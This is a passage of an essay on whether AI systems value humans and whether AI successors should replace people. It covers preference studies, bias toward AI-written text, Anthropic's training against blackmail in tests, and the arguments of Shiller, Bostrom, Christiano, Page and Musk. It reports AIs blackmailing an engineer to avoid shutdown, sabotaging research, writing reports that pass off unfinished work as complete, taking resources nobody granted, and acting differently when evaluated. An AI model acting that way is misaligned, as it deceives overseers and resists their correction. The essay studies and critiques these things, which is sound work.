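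In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, or put the questions in the middle of long software logs. Perhaps only the broad ranking is stable. A model will prefer less poverty to an asteroid strike however you ask, but its choice between two strangers could depend on a small detail of how the question is presented.

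Critics also questioned what the models were choosing between. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" a model would prefer given some news. Suppose the news is that doctors have cured somebody of malaria. A cure in Nigeria is simply good news, but a cure in the United States might also mean that malaria is spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerians more than Americans.

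The researchers replied that they had asked about terminal illness, which exists everywhere. But a critic who reran the experiment found much smaller gaps between countries when the prompt made clear that only one of the two groups would survive. A member of the original team also said the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. An AI with power over people's lives would probably reason first, so answers given without reasoning may be poor evidence of what it would decide.

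### Later tests

Arctotherium (2025), a blogger, ran a similar experiment on newer models and reported that most valued the lives of white people, men and American immigration officers less than those of other people. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which valued everyone about equally. These tests share many of the original's weaknesses, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact ratios. If one company's model values groups equally and another's doesn't, the bias isn't an unavoidable result of learning from human writing.

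*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, for preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic, which confirms that the stated preferences are coherent. But the study also found that preferences a model expresses consistently can fail to work as incentives for its behaviour.

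If a model's answers favor one outcome over another, but it doesn't work any harder to bring that outcome about, its preference is more like an opinion than a goal. That would make the alarming exchange rates less dangerous, but it would also make any stated concern for humans less reassuring.

Preferences also vary with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the deployment context. We would expect this if a model's values depend partly on the role it is playing. A model that a hospital tested in a laboratory might then have different priorities on the wards.

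### Do models favour other models?

If AI systems come to make most of the decisions in an economy, even a slight preference for each other could hurt people. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025, tested for such a preference by having language models choose between products or academic papers based on short texts about them. In each pair, a person had written one text and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the other. The models mostly favoured the AI-written texts.

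This could just mean that the AI wrote better, so the researchers had people make the same choices. People favoured the AI's writing less than the models did. The researchers included Jan Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment. They warned that AI agents making economic decisions might discriminate against humans in general.

A small bias could have a large effect on people's incomes. Suppose two shops sell equally good products, and AI shopping assistants choose the shop with AI-written descriptions 60% of the time. That shop would make 50% more sales than its rival. The rival could also use an AI to write its descriptions, but it would then have to pay an AI company to stay in business.

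*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable preference among models for their own writing over that of other models. They seem to share a taste for a style. This is different from wanting machines to prosper, and a person who learned to write like GPT-4 might benefit from it too. But someone who loses a job because of this taste is harmed as much as if the AI had acted out of loyalty to other machines.

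### Teaching a model to care

Companies can try to change the values a model picks up. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, ordinary people are chosen to represent the public; here, another language model played people drawn from American census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen in training. Because the citizens were simulated, the experiment mainly shows that training can change stated preferences.

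Anthropic has gone further than most companies in writing down the values it wants its models to have. It publishes a constitution that explains how its Claude models should behave and why. The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic wants but much weaker evidence of what Claude values, because writing down the intended values doesn't prove that the model holds them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to close this gap. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and how different kinds of training changed those rates.

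| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same conversations, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The first kind of training showed the model what to do in situations almost identical to those in the test, but it barely helped. The advice conversations were very different from the test, because a human faced the temptation and the AI only discussed it. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) worked far better. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test to match that result. They concluded that explaining why an action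 is right can teach more than demonstrating it.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results.

One explanation is that Claude treated the test as the start of a drama and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The researchers took this to mean that the models hadn't fully adopted the character they wanted them to have.

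It is unclear how well such training carries over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on examples resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehavior on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. Kutasov and colleagues still say they can't rule out that it would take catastrophic action in a situation they haven't tried.

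OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the effects of adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to a model's training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model less aligned on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of conversations and tasks, it made little difference which kind of document the model had been trained on.

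The two companies used different models and documents, so Anthropic's stories may have been better for the purpose. But Anthropic's researchers are cautious too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like the blackmail test improved its score on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

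This matters a lot for a superintelligence, because taking over the world would be very unlike anything in its training. A model that has learned not to blackmail engineers might have learned respect for people in general, or only a rule against blackmailing engineers.

### From a questionnaire to a superintelligence

The experiments give some support to Christiano's side of the dispute over whether AIs would care slightly about people, because models that learn from human writing seem to pick up some regard for people. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to object more strongly to gaining power by coercion.

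That regard isn't dependable, even in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that write reports convincing reviewers that unfinished work is complete. Occasionally the reports convinced even reviewers who had instructions to look for this kind of cheating. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took resources that nobody had given them. A person who behaved this way might never hurt anyone, but you wouldn't give them absolute power.

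*Utility Engineering* found that as models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even when different companies had built them. The paper suggests that this happened because the models learned from much of the same text, so the result may not be evidence that intelligence leads to morality. To test the orthogonality thesis this way, someone would have to train very capable models on very different material and see whether their utilities were still alike.

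More capable models were also less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had reversed. This roughly fits Bostrom's argument that intelligent agents will tend to protect their goals, though the researchers found no sign that the models actively resisted such changes. If this trend continues, it would help us when a model had good values before it became powerful, but it would also make a model with bad values harder to correct.

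The form of the fitted curves is more hopeful. Suppose a machine has resources R, spends x of them on people and the rest on its own projects, and adds up the two utilities:

a × ln x + c × ln(R − x)

A machine with these utilities does best by spending a share a/(a + c) of its resources on people, however rich it becomes, where a is the weight it gives to people and c is the weight it gives to its own projects. If it cared about its own projects a billion times as much as about us, we would still get about a billionth of everything, which Greenblatt estimates is about what it would take to leave us a habitable Earth. Even this slight care would protect us, because a larger prize would not outweigh it.

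It would be rash to rely on this, because the curves describe answers to questions about modest numbers of people and might take another shape when the alternative was a galaxy. A model asked which painting to save from a fire can also recognize that the fire is hypothetical. Needham and colleagues, cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), found that language models often detect when someone is evaluating them. An AI with a real opportunity to take over might detect that its choice would have real consequences and choose differently, and nobody can safely test what it would do.

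## The argument that better successors should replace us

Tests of current models may help us guess whether machines would spare us, but they can't settle whether machines should replace us. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction and leave them the Earth's resources.

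He means that we would die out by having no children, or fewer in each generation, not that anyone should kill us. He doesn't want to force this on anyone, and he allows that people may have a right to go on having children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the decent thing to do, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

So his argument doesn't support a paperclip maximiser wiping us out. The machine would kill people who wanted to live, and there might be nobody afterwards whose life went well.

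### Shiller's premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. We will be able to leave out faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy, so these beings could have much better lives than humans.
3. Resources are limited, and land, energy and effort would produce more wellbeing if we spent them on artificial beings.
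4. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be comparatively small.
6. Therefore, we should let humanity die out and use the resources for artificial beings.

The argument's main moral premise is premise 4, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from most people's belief that we shouldn't gain a little for ourselves if doing so would make future generations much worse off.

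Suppose a country can either burn its coal or conserve it. The choice affects where people work and whom they meet, so entirely different people will be alive a century later depending on what the country chooses. They will have a wellbeing of 40 if it burns the coal and 80 if it conserves it. The people at 40 can't complain that the country made them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise exist. Most of us still think it would be wrong to burn the coal, so we must be comparing levels of wellbeing, not looking for someone who is made worse off. Shiller argues that if this comparison gives us a reason not to choose the population at 40 over the one at 80, it also gives us a reason to choose the one at 80.

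He adds that nearly every important policy will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we might have to reject policies that were good overall.

Shiller's principle requires a duty to choose the happiest possible heirs, but we might only owe a decent world to whoever comes after us. Similarly, it would be wrong for me to sell my children's house to pay for a holiday, but that doesn't mean I should leave the house to whichever stranger would enjoy it most.

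The word "comparatively" is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Shiller hopes for a utopia that lasts forever, with benefits that add up over generations, and almost any sacrifice is small compared with that. He wants the last humans to be comfortable, but his principle would allow them to suffer a great deal if the utopia were good enough.

### Which premise to reject

Shiller accepts that some readers will take his argument as evidence that one of his assumptions is false, and he asks them to say which. The table lists the main objections by premise.

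| Objection | Premise it denies | Shiller's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't be conscious, or we could never know that they were | 1 | This is reasonable, but we may learn otherwise |
| Imperfections make life worthwhile | 2 | We could give artificial beings the most useful imperfections |
| We could perfect humans instead | 2 and 3 | It is easier to start from scratch, and human bodies need a lot of resources |
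| There is room for both | 3 | Artificial beings would make better use of our share |
| Creating happy beings doesn't make up for the human lives we forgo | 4 | Few people accept that we owe future generations so little |
| The last humans would be miserable | 5 | They would have each other and their artificial descendants for company |

#### Would anyone be there?

Shiller's case for conscious machines is that neurons seem to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do. If engineers connected enough artificial neurons in the right way, the result should behave like a person. He admits that people could still argue about whether it felt anything.

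Suppose the successors would have ten times our wellbeing if they were conscious and none if they weren't. Someone who simply maximised expected wellbeing would replace us if the chance of consciousness was above 10%. If the successors would have a thousand times our wellbeing, even a 0.2% chance would be enough, so this person would accept a 99.8% risk of leaving the world to machines that felt nothing. Most people would want to be much surer that the machines were conscious before doing something they couldn't undo.

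#### Could we improve ourselves instead?

Shiller's reply about imperfections is convincing. We don't teach children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate financial security later. If some struggle is good for us, evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount, and a designer could choose the amount that made life best.

He is less convincing about improving humans. He thinks our genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that we may never be able to remove our worst traits. But a civilisation that could design any mind it liked might also be able to upload humans and repair the copies. The copies wouldn't need farmland, so the objection that human bodies take a lot of resources to sustain wouldn't apply to them.

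#### Can one life make up for another?

The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If he is right, we have no duty to create artificial beings, however happy they would be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. They expect more people to accept a weaker version, which gives extra weight to people who already exist but doesn't ignore everyone else.

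Killing people is harder to justify than not having children. Anyone who used Shiller's argument to excuse a violent takeover would need to add a claim he doesn't make, that creating a happy being can make up for killing someone who doesn't want to die.

People alive today could lose something even if humanity died out peacefully. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many people would become despondent if they knew humanity was about to end, because much of what they value depends on others carrying on after them. Artificial descendants might comfort a physicist who wanted somebody to finish her research, but they would do less for someone who wanted grandchildren.

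### Beings that get more out of everything

Shiller says that artificial beings would use resources more efficiently than we do, and Shulman and Bostrom explain how large the difference could be. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined an extreme case, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from eating people that utilitarians would apparently have to let it eat everyone.

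Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways:

- **They could be cheap to keep.** If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would give them 120 months of life for every month of ours.
- **They could feel more pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers wouldn't have to copy this.
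- **They could be easy to please.** If wellbeing means getting what you want, a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars is already doing very well.
- **They could think faster.** A mind running a thousand times faster than ours could experience a thousand years in one. It would also need roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so this would help each individual more than it increased the total.

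Some of these examples depend on a particular theory of wellbeing. The example of the mind that is pleased about the stars could equally be a reason to doubt that wellbeing is just getting what you want. But digital minds could take few resources to sustain under almost any theory.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper confuses a being that gains more than any human could with a group that gains more in total only because it has so many members. The difference matters to anyone who doesn't think we can simply add up benefits. Such a person might give their only dose of a drug to the patient it would help most, but refuse to let someone die to cure a million headaches.

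Even people who aren't utilitarians would have trouble sharing a society with such beings. If 8 billion people on a basic income of $20,000 a year had to share the money equally with 792 billion digital minds, each would get $200 a year. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. If each mind had a vote, humans would have 1% of the votes on whether to change the policy.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes from similar worries that humans have a reason not to create beings with stronger claims than ours. Not creating them would avoid the conflict, but it would also give up an enormous amount of happiness if their lives would be as good as Shulman and Bostrom suppose.

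### Nearly everything for them and a sliver for us

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Suppose that all the resources together would produce 1 unit of wellbeing if humans had them and 1,000 units if super-beneficiaries did. A then produces 1 unit and B produces 1,000. C produces

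0.9999 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 999.9

units, so a total utilitarian should consider C about 99.99% as good as B.

Shulman and Bostrom think C might also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make everyone so rich. This depends on how rich people become and how much more they want once they are rich. Suppose the human population stays the same, and every tenfold increase in resources improves people's lives by the same amount. C gives us a ten-thousandth of the resources that A does, so we miss four of these increases.

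| Total resources | Tenfold increases under A | Under C | C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million times what we use now | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| The Sun's whole output | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| A hundred billion galaxies | 35 | 31 | 89% |

So Shulman and Bostrom's figure is roughly right for a civilisation that spreads across the reachable universe. It is too high for one that stays near the Sun, unless people eventually want hardly anything more. But even in the first row, C would leave us a hundred times as rich as we are today.

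C weakens the case for replacement because Shiller's argument is strongest when we have to choose between A and B. If C is possible, we can create almost all the happy beings he wants and still survive. Going from C to B would then increase total wellbeing by about 0.01%, while humans would lose everything. Shiller partly accepts this. In reply to people who value diversity, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities, in which case humanity wouldn't go extinct.

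A strict total utilitarian, who wouldn't even leave us the Milky Way, would certainly not leave us ten million galaxies, which is 0.01% of a hundred billion. But it takes very little doubt to change the answer. Suppose you score each policy from 0 to 1 on each moral view you take seriously. On the total utilitarian view, B scores 1 and C scores 0.9999. On a view that counts only existing humans, B scores 0 and C scores 0.89. C then does better overall if you think there is more than about one chance in 9,000 that the second view is right. (If you compared the numbers of happy lives instead of using these scores, total utilitarianism would swamp the other view.)

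#### Keeping the bargain

Making C last would be much harder. Once super-beneficiaries were in the majority, they could argue, perhaps correctly, that they would do far more good with our ten million galaxies than we would, and they could outvote us.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest filling the world mostly with happy digital minds that want humans to keep their privileges. They compare this to how societies already pay to protect elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But it may be wrong to design someone to want you to have privileges. We would probably object if parents engineered their children to enjoy serving them.

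They also suggest asking whether we would accept a rule if it applied to humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they made, or require them to set aside money for each one. If people could copy themselves, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds need not be prejudiced, and they would stop a fast-growing population from taking our share by numbers alone.

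### Children of the mind

Others see AI more as our offspring than as a better use of resources. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wasn't very alarmed by future machines because he considered them our "mind children", made in our likeness but more powerful. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also compares AI systems to children. He says we guide and teach our children but don't try to control them like machines.

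According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. He said that our understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future, which he thought should be a crime.

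Parents can usually expect their children to love some of the same things they do, but an AI might love none of them, and calling it our child doesn't change that. If Sutton is right that consciousness can continue without us, we still need to know which machines would be conscious.

#### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, tries to answer this with the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could simply be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where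 most people would disagree with him.

According to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, in Today's General Counsel, two of Faggella's criteria for a successor are consciousness and *autopoiesis*, the ability to generate and maintain itself. He also wants it to discover new kinds of meaning and value, a goal he calls "axiological cosmism". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella also talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machines. He still finds the arguments compelling, though he now disagrees with them.

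Consciousness is an important requirement because it rules out Bostrom's "uninhabited society". Autopoiesis rules out much less, since bacteria have it and so would a paperclip maximiser that built its own factories and repaired itself. A mind could also be conscious, maintain itself and discover things we can't imagine, but still be cruel or unhappy. Shiller would reject an unhappy successor because he wants replacement to make lives better, but it isn't clear that Faggella's criteria would rule one out.

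They would still exclude many machines that companies might build. Faggella himself warns that companies are racing ahead with too little moral reflection. Someone can therefore want both a worthy successor and slower AI development.

Guests on The Trajectory podcast disagree about what a successor should be. The episode *Martin Rees* describes the astronomer's view that humans are a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. For Rees, the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species. In the episode *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI, and creating it wouldn't require humans to disappear.

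Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives more specific conditions for accepting AI successors. He would like them to be conscious and to be clearly separate individuals, since a huge number of copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He also hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines, but it might have no use for music.

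### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Christiano asked in 2018 whether an AI that didn't share our goals might still do something valuable with the universe. He was thinking mainly about what it would do with distant stars and galaxies, not about what would happen to people on Earth.

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must produce a future more than 90% as good as an aligned AI would. Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing at alignment. But he was very unsure, and said more thought could change his estimate to zero or to over 90%.

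He warned against confusing compassion for an AI with approval of its plans. A conscious AI might deserve our help and still do something terrible with the universe. He thought comparing AI to a company was as accurate as comparing it to a child. An automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit is as realistic a picture as our artificial children making strange new art among the stars. Companies could also train such an AI to seem lovable, and anyone who doubted it would then look heartless.

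*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often dismiss unaligned AIs because they imagine paperclip maximisers. An AI that learned from human writing might have much less alien goals. But that doesn't justify a figure as high as 90%, since people with recognisably human goals have done dreadful things with power.

#### Christiano's tests

One of Christiano's tests applies the golden rule. If we would want powerful aliens to give us a chance, perhaps we should give minds like theirs a chance too. He found this most persuasive for an AI that came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, because we would then have little reason to think we were better.

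He illustrated this with a plan he himself called insane. We would simulate a planet until intelligent life evolved there. Shortly before its inhabitants reached our level of technology, we would show them the real world and let them take over. To stop ruthless civilisations from taking advantage of us, we would release only those that would do the same for someone else if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction.

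We could do some of this testing without simulating an entire civilisation. For example, Christiano thought we might predict what modern humanity would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at once. If only a tenth of civilisations passed, we would have to test ten times as many as if they all did. He also noted that we might be inside such a test ourselves, which would give us a selfish reason to pass it. Matolcsi later offered unaligned AIs a similar reason to spare us.

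One reader objected that the test refers to itself. A civilisation passes if it would hand control to other civilisations that would pass, so we would have to predict its predictions about them, which the reader thought could be as hard as alignment. But the test covers how a mind would treat others when it had power over them, which Faggella's criteria leave out, so an automated PepsiCo could be conscious and still fail the test.

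#### The value of waiting

Christiano concluded that we should strongly prefer an aligned AI, even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI would let us think for longer and still choose a successor later. He regarded unaligned successors as a possible fallback in case alignment proved too difficult.

This also gives us a reason not to act on Shiller's argument as soon as we can. By Ord's estimate, if we spent a thousand years finding out whether artificial beings were conscious and what made their lives good, we would lose only about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. Beings on Earth would also miss a thousand years of happiness, but that is little compared with a future of millions of years. In return, we would be much less likely to make an irreversible mistake.

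### Three views of extinction

Torres divides views about human extinction into three groups, which disagree about whether our being gone would be bad, apart from how we die out. On *equivalence views*, the only bad things about extinction are the suffering and early deaths that lead up to it. *Further-loss views* add the loss of whatever the future would have contained, such as happiness, art and knowledge. On *pro-extinction views*, a world without us would be better than one in which we continue, though most people who hold these views would condemn killing us. The table applies all three to replacement.

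| View | Machines kill everyone | We die out peacefully and happy machines follow | We die out peacefully and nothing conscious follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse if what we value ends too | Depends on whether machines continue what we value | An enormous loss |
| Pro-extinction | A terrible way to reach a better state | Better without us, but the machines may bring new problems | Better |

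Equivalence views permit the peaceful extinction Shiller describes, but they don't imply that we should choose it. If nobody loses anything when we leave an empty world behind, it is hard to see why we must fill that world with happy machines.

Further-loss views give the strongest support for replacement and some of the strongest objections to it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, because it would prevent so much future happiness. If machines could be happier than our descendants, the same reasoning would favour machines. But Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. If you value human friendships, songs and family jokes, you will probably want them to continue, even if they could be replaced by something judged more valuable.

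Pro-extinction views only partly support Shiller's argument. He cites the philosopher David Benatar on how bad human life is, but Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. If the artificial beings felt any pain, Benatar's reasoning would count against creating them too. Someone who wanted humans gone for the sake of nature might object just as much to clearing forests for data centres. In a footnote, Shiller says it would be about as plausible to eradicate all animal life as well, to end the suffering of wild animals.

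Many successionists are hard to classify because they may be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but would consider it a catastrophe if intelligence disappeared too. Some of the confusion comes from the word "humanity", which Bostrom has defined as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By this definition, a machine could kill every person alive without making humanity extinct.

### Why the idea appeals to people

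Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread, and sets aside whether they are true. He thinks they spread because they relieve a painful tension. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could destroy us, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine machines making our achievements obsolete, and frightening to imagine them killing us. Believing that our replacement is the next step in progress lets the builders see themselves as heroes and expect the future to be fine.

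Kulveit thinks people assemble this story from existing ideas. Some make humans seem worse, such as guilt about what we have done to nature. Others make AI seem better, such as the comparison with children, or make our defeat seem inevitable. On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Samuel discussed another source, the old religious hope of salvation. AI systems may contribute too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect it.

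This plausibly explains why someone might want to believe in succession, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. A patient may believe a doctor's reassurance about a lump because the alternative is terrifying, and the lump may still be harmless. Whether Shiller's premises about consciousness and resources are true doesn't depend on whether anyone finds them comforting.

One of Kulveit's readers pointed out that you could write a similar post about people who worry about AI. They also get to be heroes, since they are trying to save the world. Shiller, for his part, suspects that his critics are attached to their own species and are looking for reasons to justify it. If explaining a belief's appeal were enough to refute it, both sides would be wrong. (Some opponents openly rely on their attachment. *Why I am not a successionist* compares preferring humans to preferring your own family.)

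If Kulveit is right that successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is weak evidence for it. To show that it is wrong, we still need arguments about succession itself, and Kulveit offers some in an appendix. He accepts that a future humanity might reasonably choose to hand over to something else. But he thinks humans could first become much wiser, individually and together, and that people often end up using arguments for an ideal successor to defend whichever one we happen to build.

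## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

Shiller suspects his critics are simply attached to their own species. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made the same complaint to Elon Musk in 2015, calling him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk says OpenAI exists because of this insult.

### What Page is supposed to have said

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI industry, describes an argument between Musk and Page on the first night of a three-day party in the Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday. They disagreed about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He said many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page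 grew frustrated and called him a specieist.

There is good evidence that Page used the word. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was by the pool that night and thought Page seemed outnumbered, reported it in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), six years before the Times did. The Times reporters spoke to two guests, but one of them could have been Tegmark, so the two accounts may not be independent. The date is a little less certain. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a party in 2013, but the Times and Musk's testimony put it in 2015.

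Tegmark's book also records Page's general view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about it, in which Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

Musk is the only source for a harsher remark by Page. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The Times account doesn't include this. Musk also had a reason to make Page sound reckless, because his case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity to protect the public. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk wanted more than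 $150 billion in damages. The jury sided with OpenAI, though it didn't have to decide what Page had said. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Page hasn't commented.

Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google, so the friendship may have ended over that hire rather than over philosophy.

Tegmark explains "specieist" as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are silicon-based. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview from December, Musk recalls telling Page that we must make sure humans still exist in the future, and not only machine consciousness. Musk says Page then called him a speciesist, and he asked which team Page was on. Tegmark's definition doesn't quite fit what Musk remembers saying, because someone can want humans to survive without thinking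 that silicon minds are inferior.

### The bootloader post

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. On October 5, 2026, Musk seemed to welcome that role, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

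Torres (2026) collects some of the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, found it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk had reframed his old warning but was still worried about safety.

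Musk didn't mention in the post what would happen to humans. He might have meant that our history would be a success even if we died out, or only that spreading intelligence would be a fine human achievement.

His later interviews suggest something in between. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of another interview from later in October, reports his view that humans can't realistically stay in control of machines a million times smarter than we are. He expected such machines to watch us from a distance, as we watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In the December interview, he said humans shouldn't step aside. His favourite future was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

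That would be a handover rather than a replacement, so Marcus's reading seems too harsh. But a handover isn't very reassuring, because chimpanzees in a reserve keep their lives and some of their land only as long as we choose to protect them.

The December interviewer also asked why human consciousness should be superior to an advanced AI's if God didn't make us in his image. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) quotes part of Musk's reply. He thought there was a "good chance" that a creator did make us in his image, and added that "we are the gods" to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. But if resembling your creator gives you special standing, Optimus could have some too, since it was made to resemble us.

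### Singer's argument about animals

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, so a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it. Racists break this rule by giving less weight to the pain of people of another race, and speciesists do the same to members of another species. Singer accepts that we can treat species differently, because their interests differ. For example, a pig has a strong interest in not spending its life in a crate but no interest in voting.

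One might reply that humans matter more because we can reason, talk and make moral choices. Singer answers that babies and some people with severe brain damage can do less of this than a pig can. If we would perform a painful experiment on the pig but not on them, we must care about something other than these abilities, and he thinks it is just species.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects this way of comparing people with animals. She thinks our duties to such people come largely from relationships, since every one of them is somebody's child, rather than from their abilities. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that only abilities matter. But it doesn't justify ignoring a pig's pain, and it might eventually give some moral standing to a machine that had lived in a family for years.

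#### Does it apply to machines?

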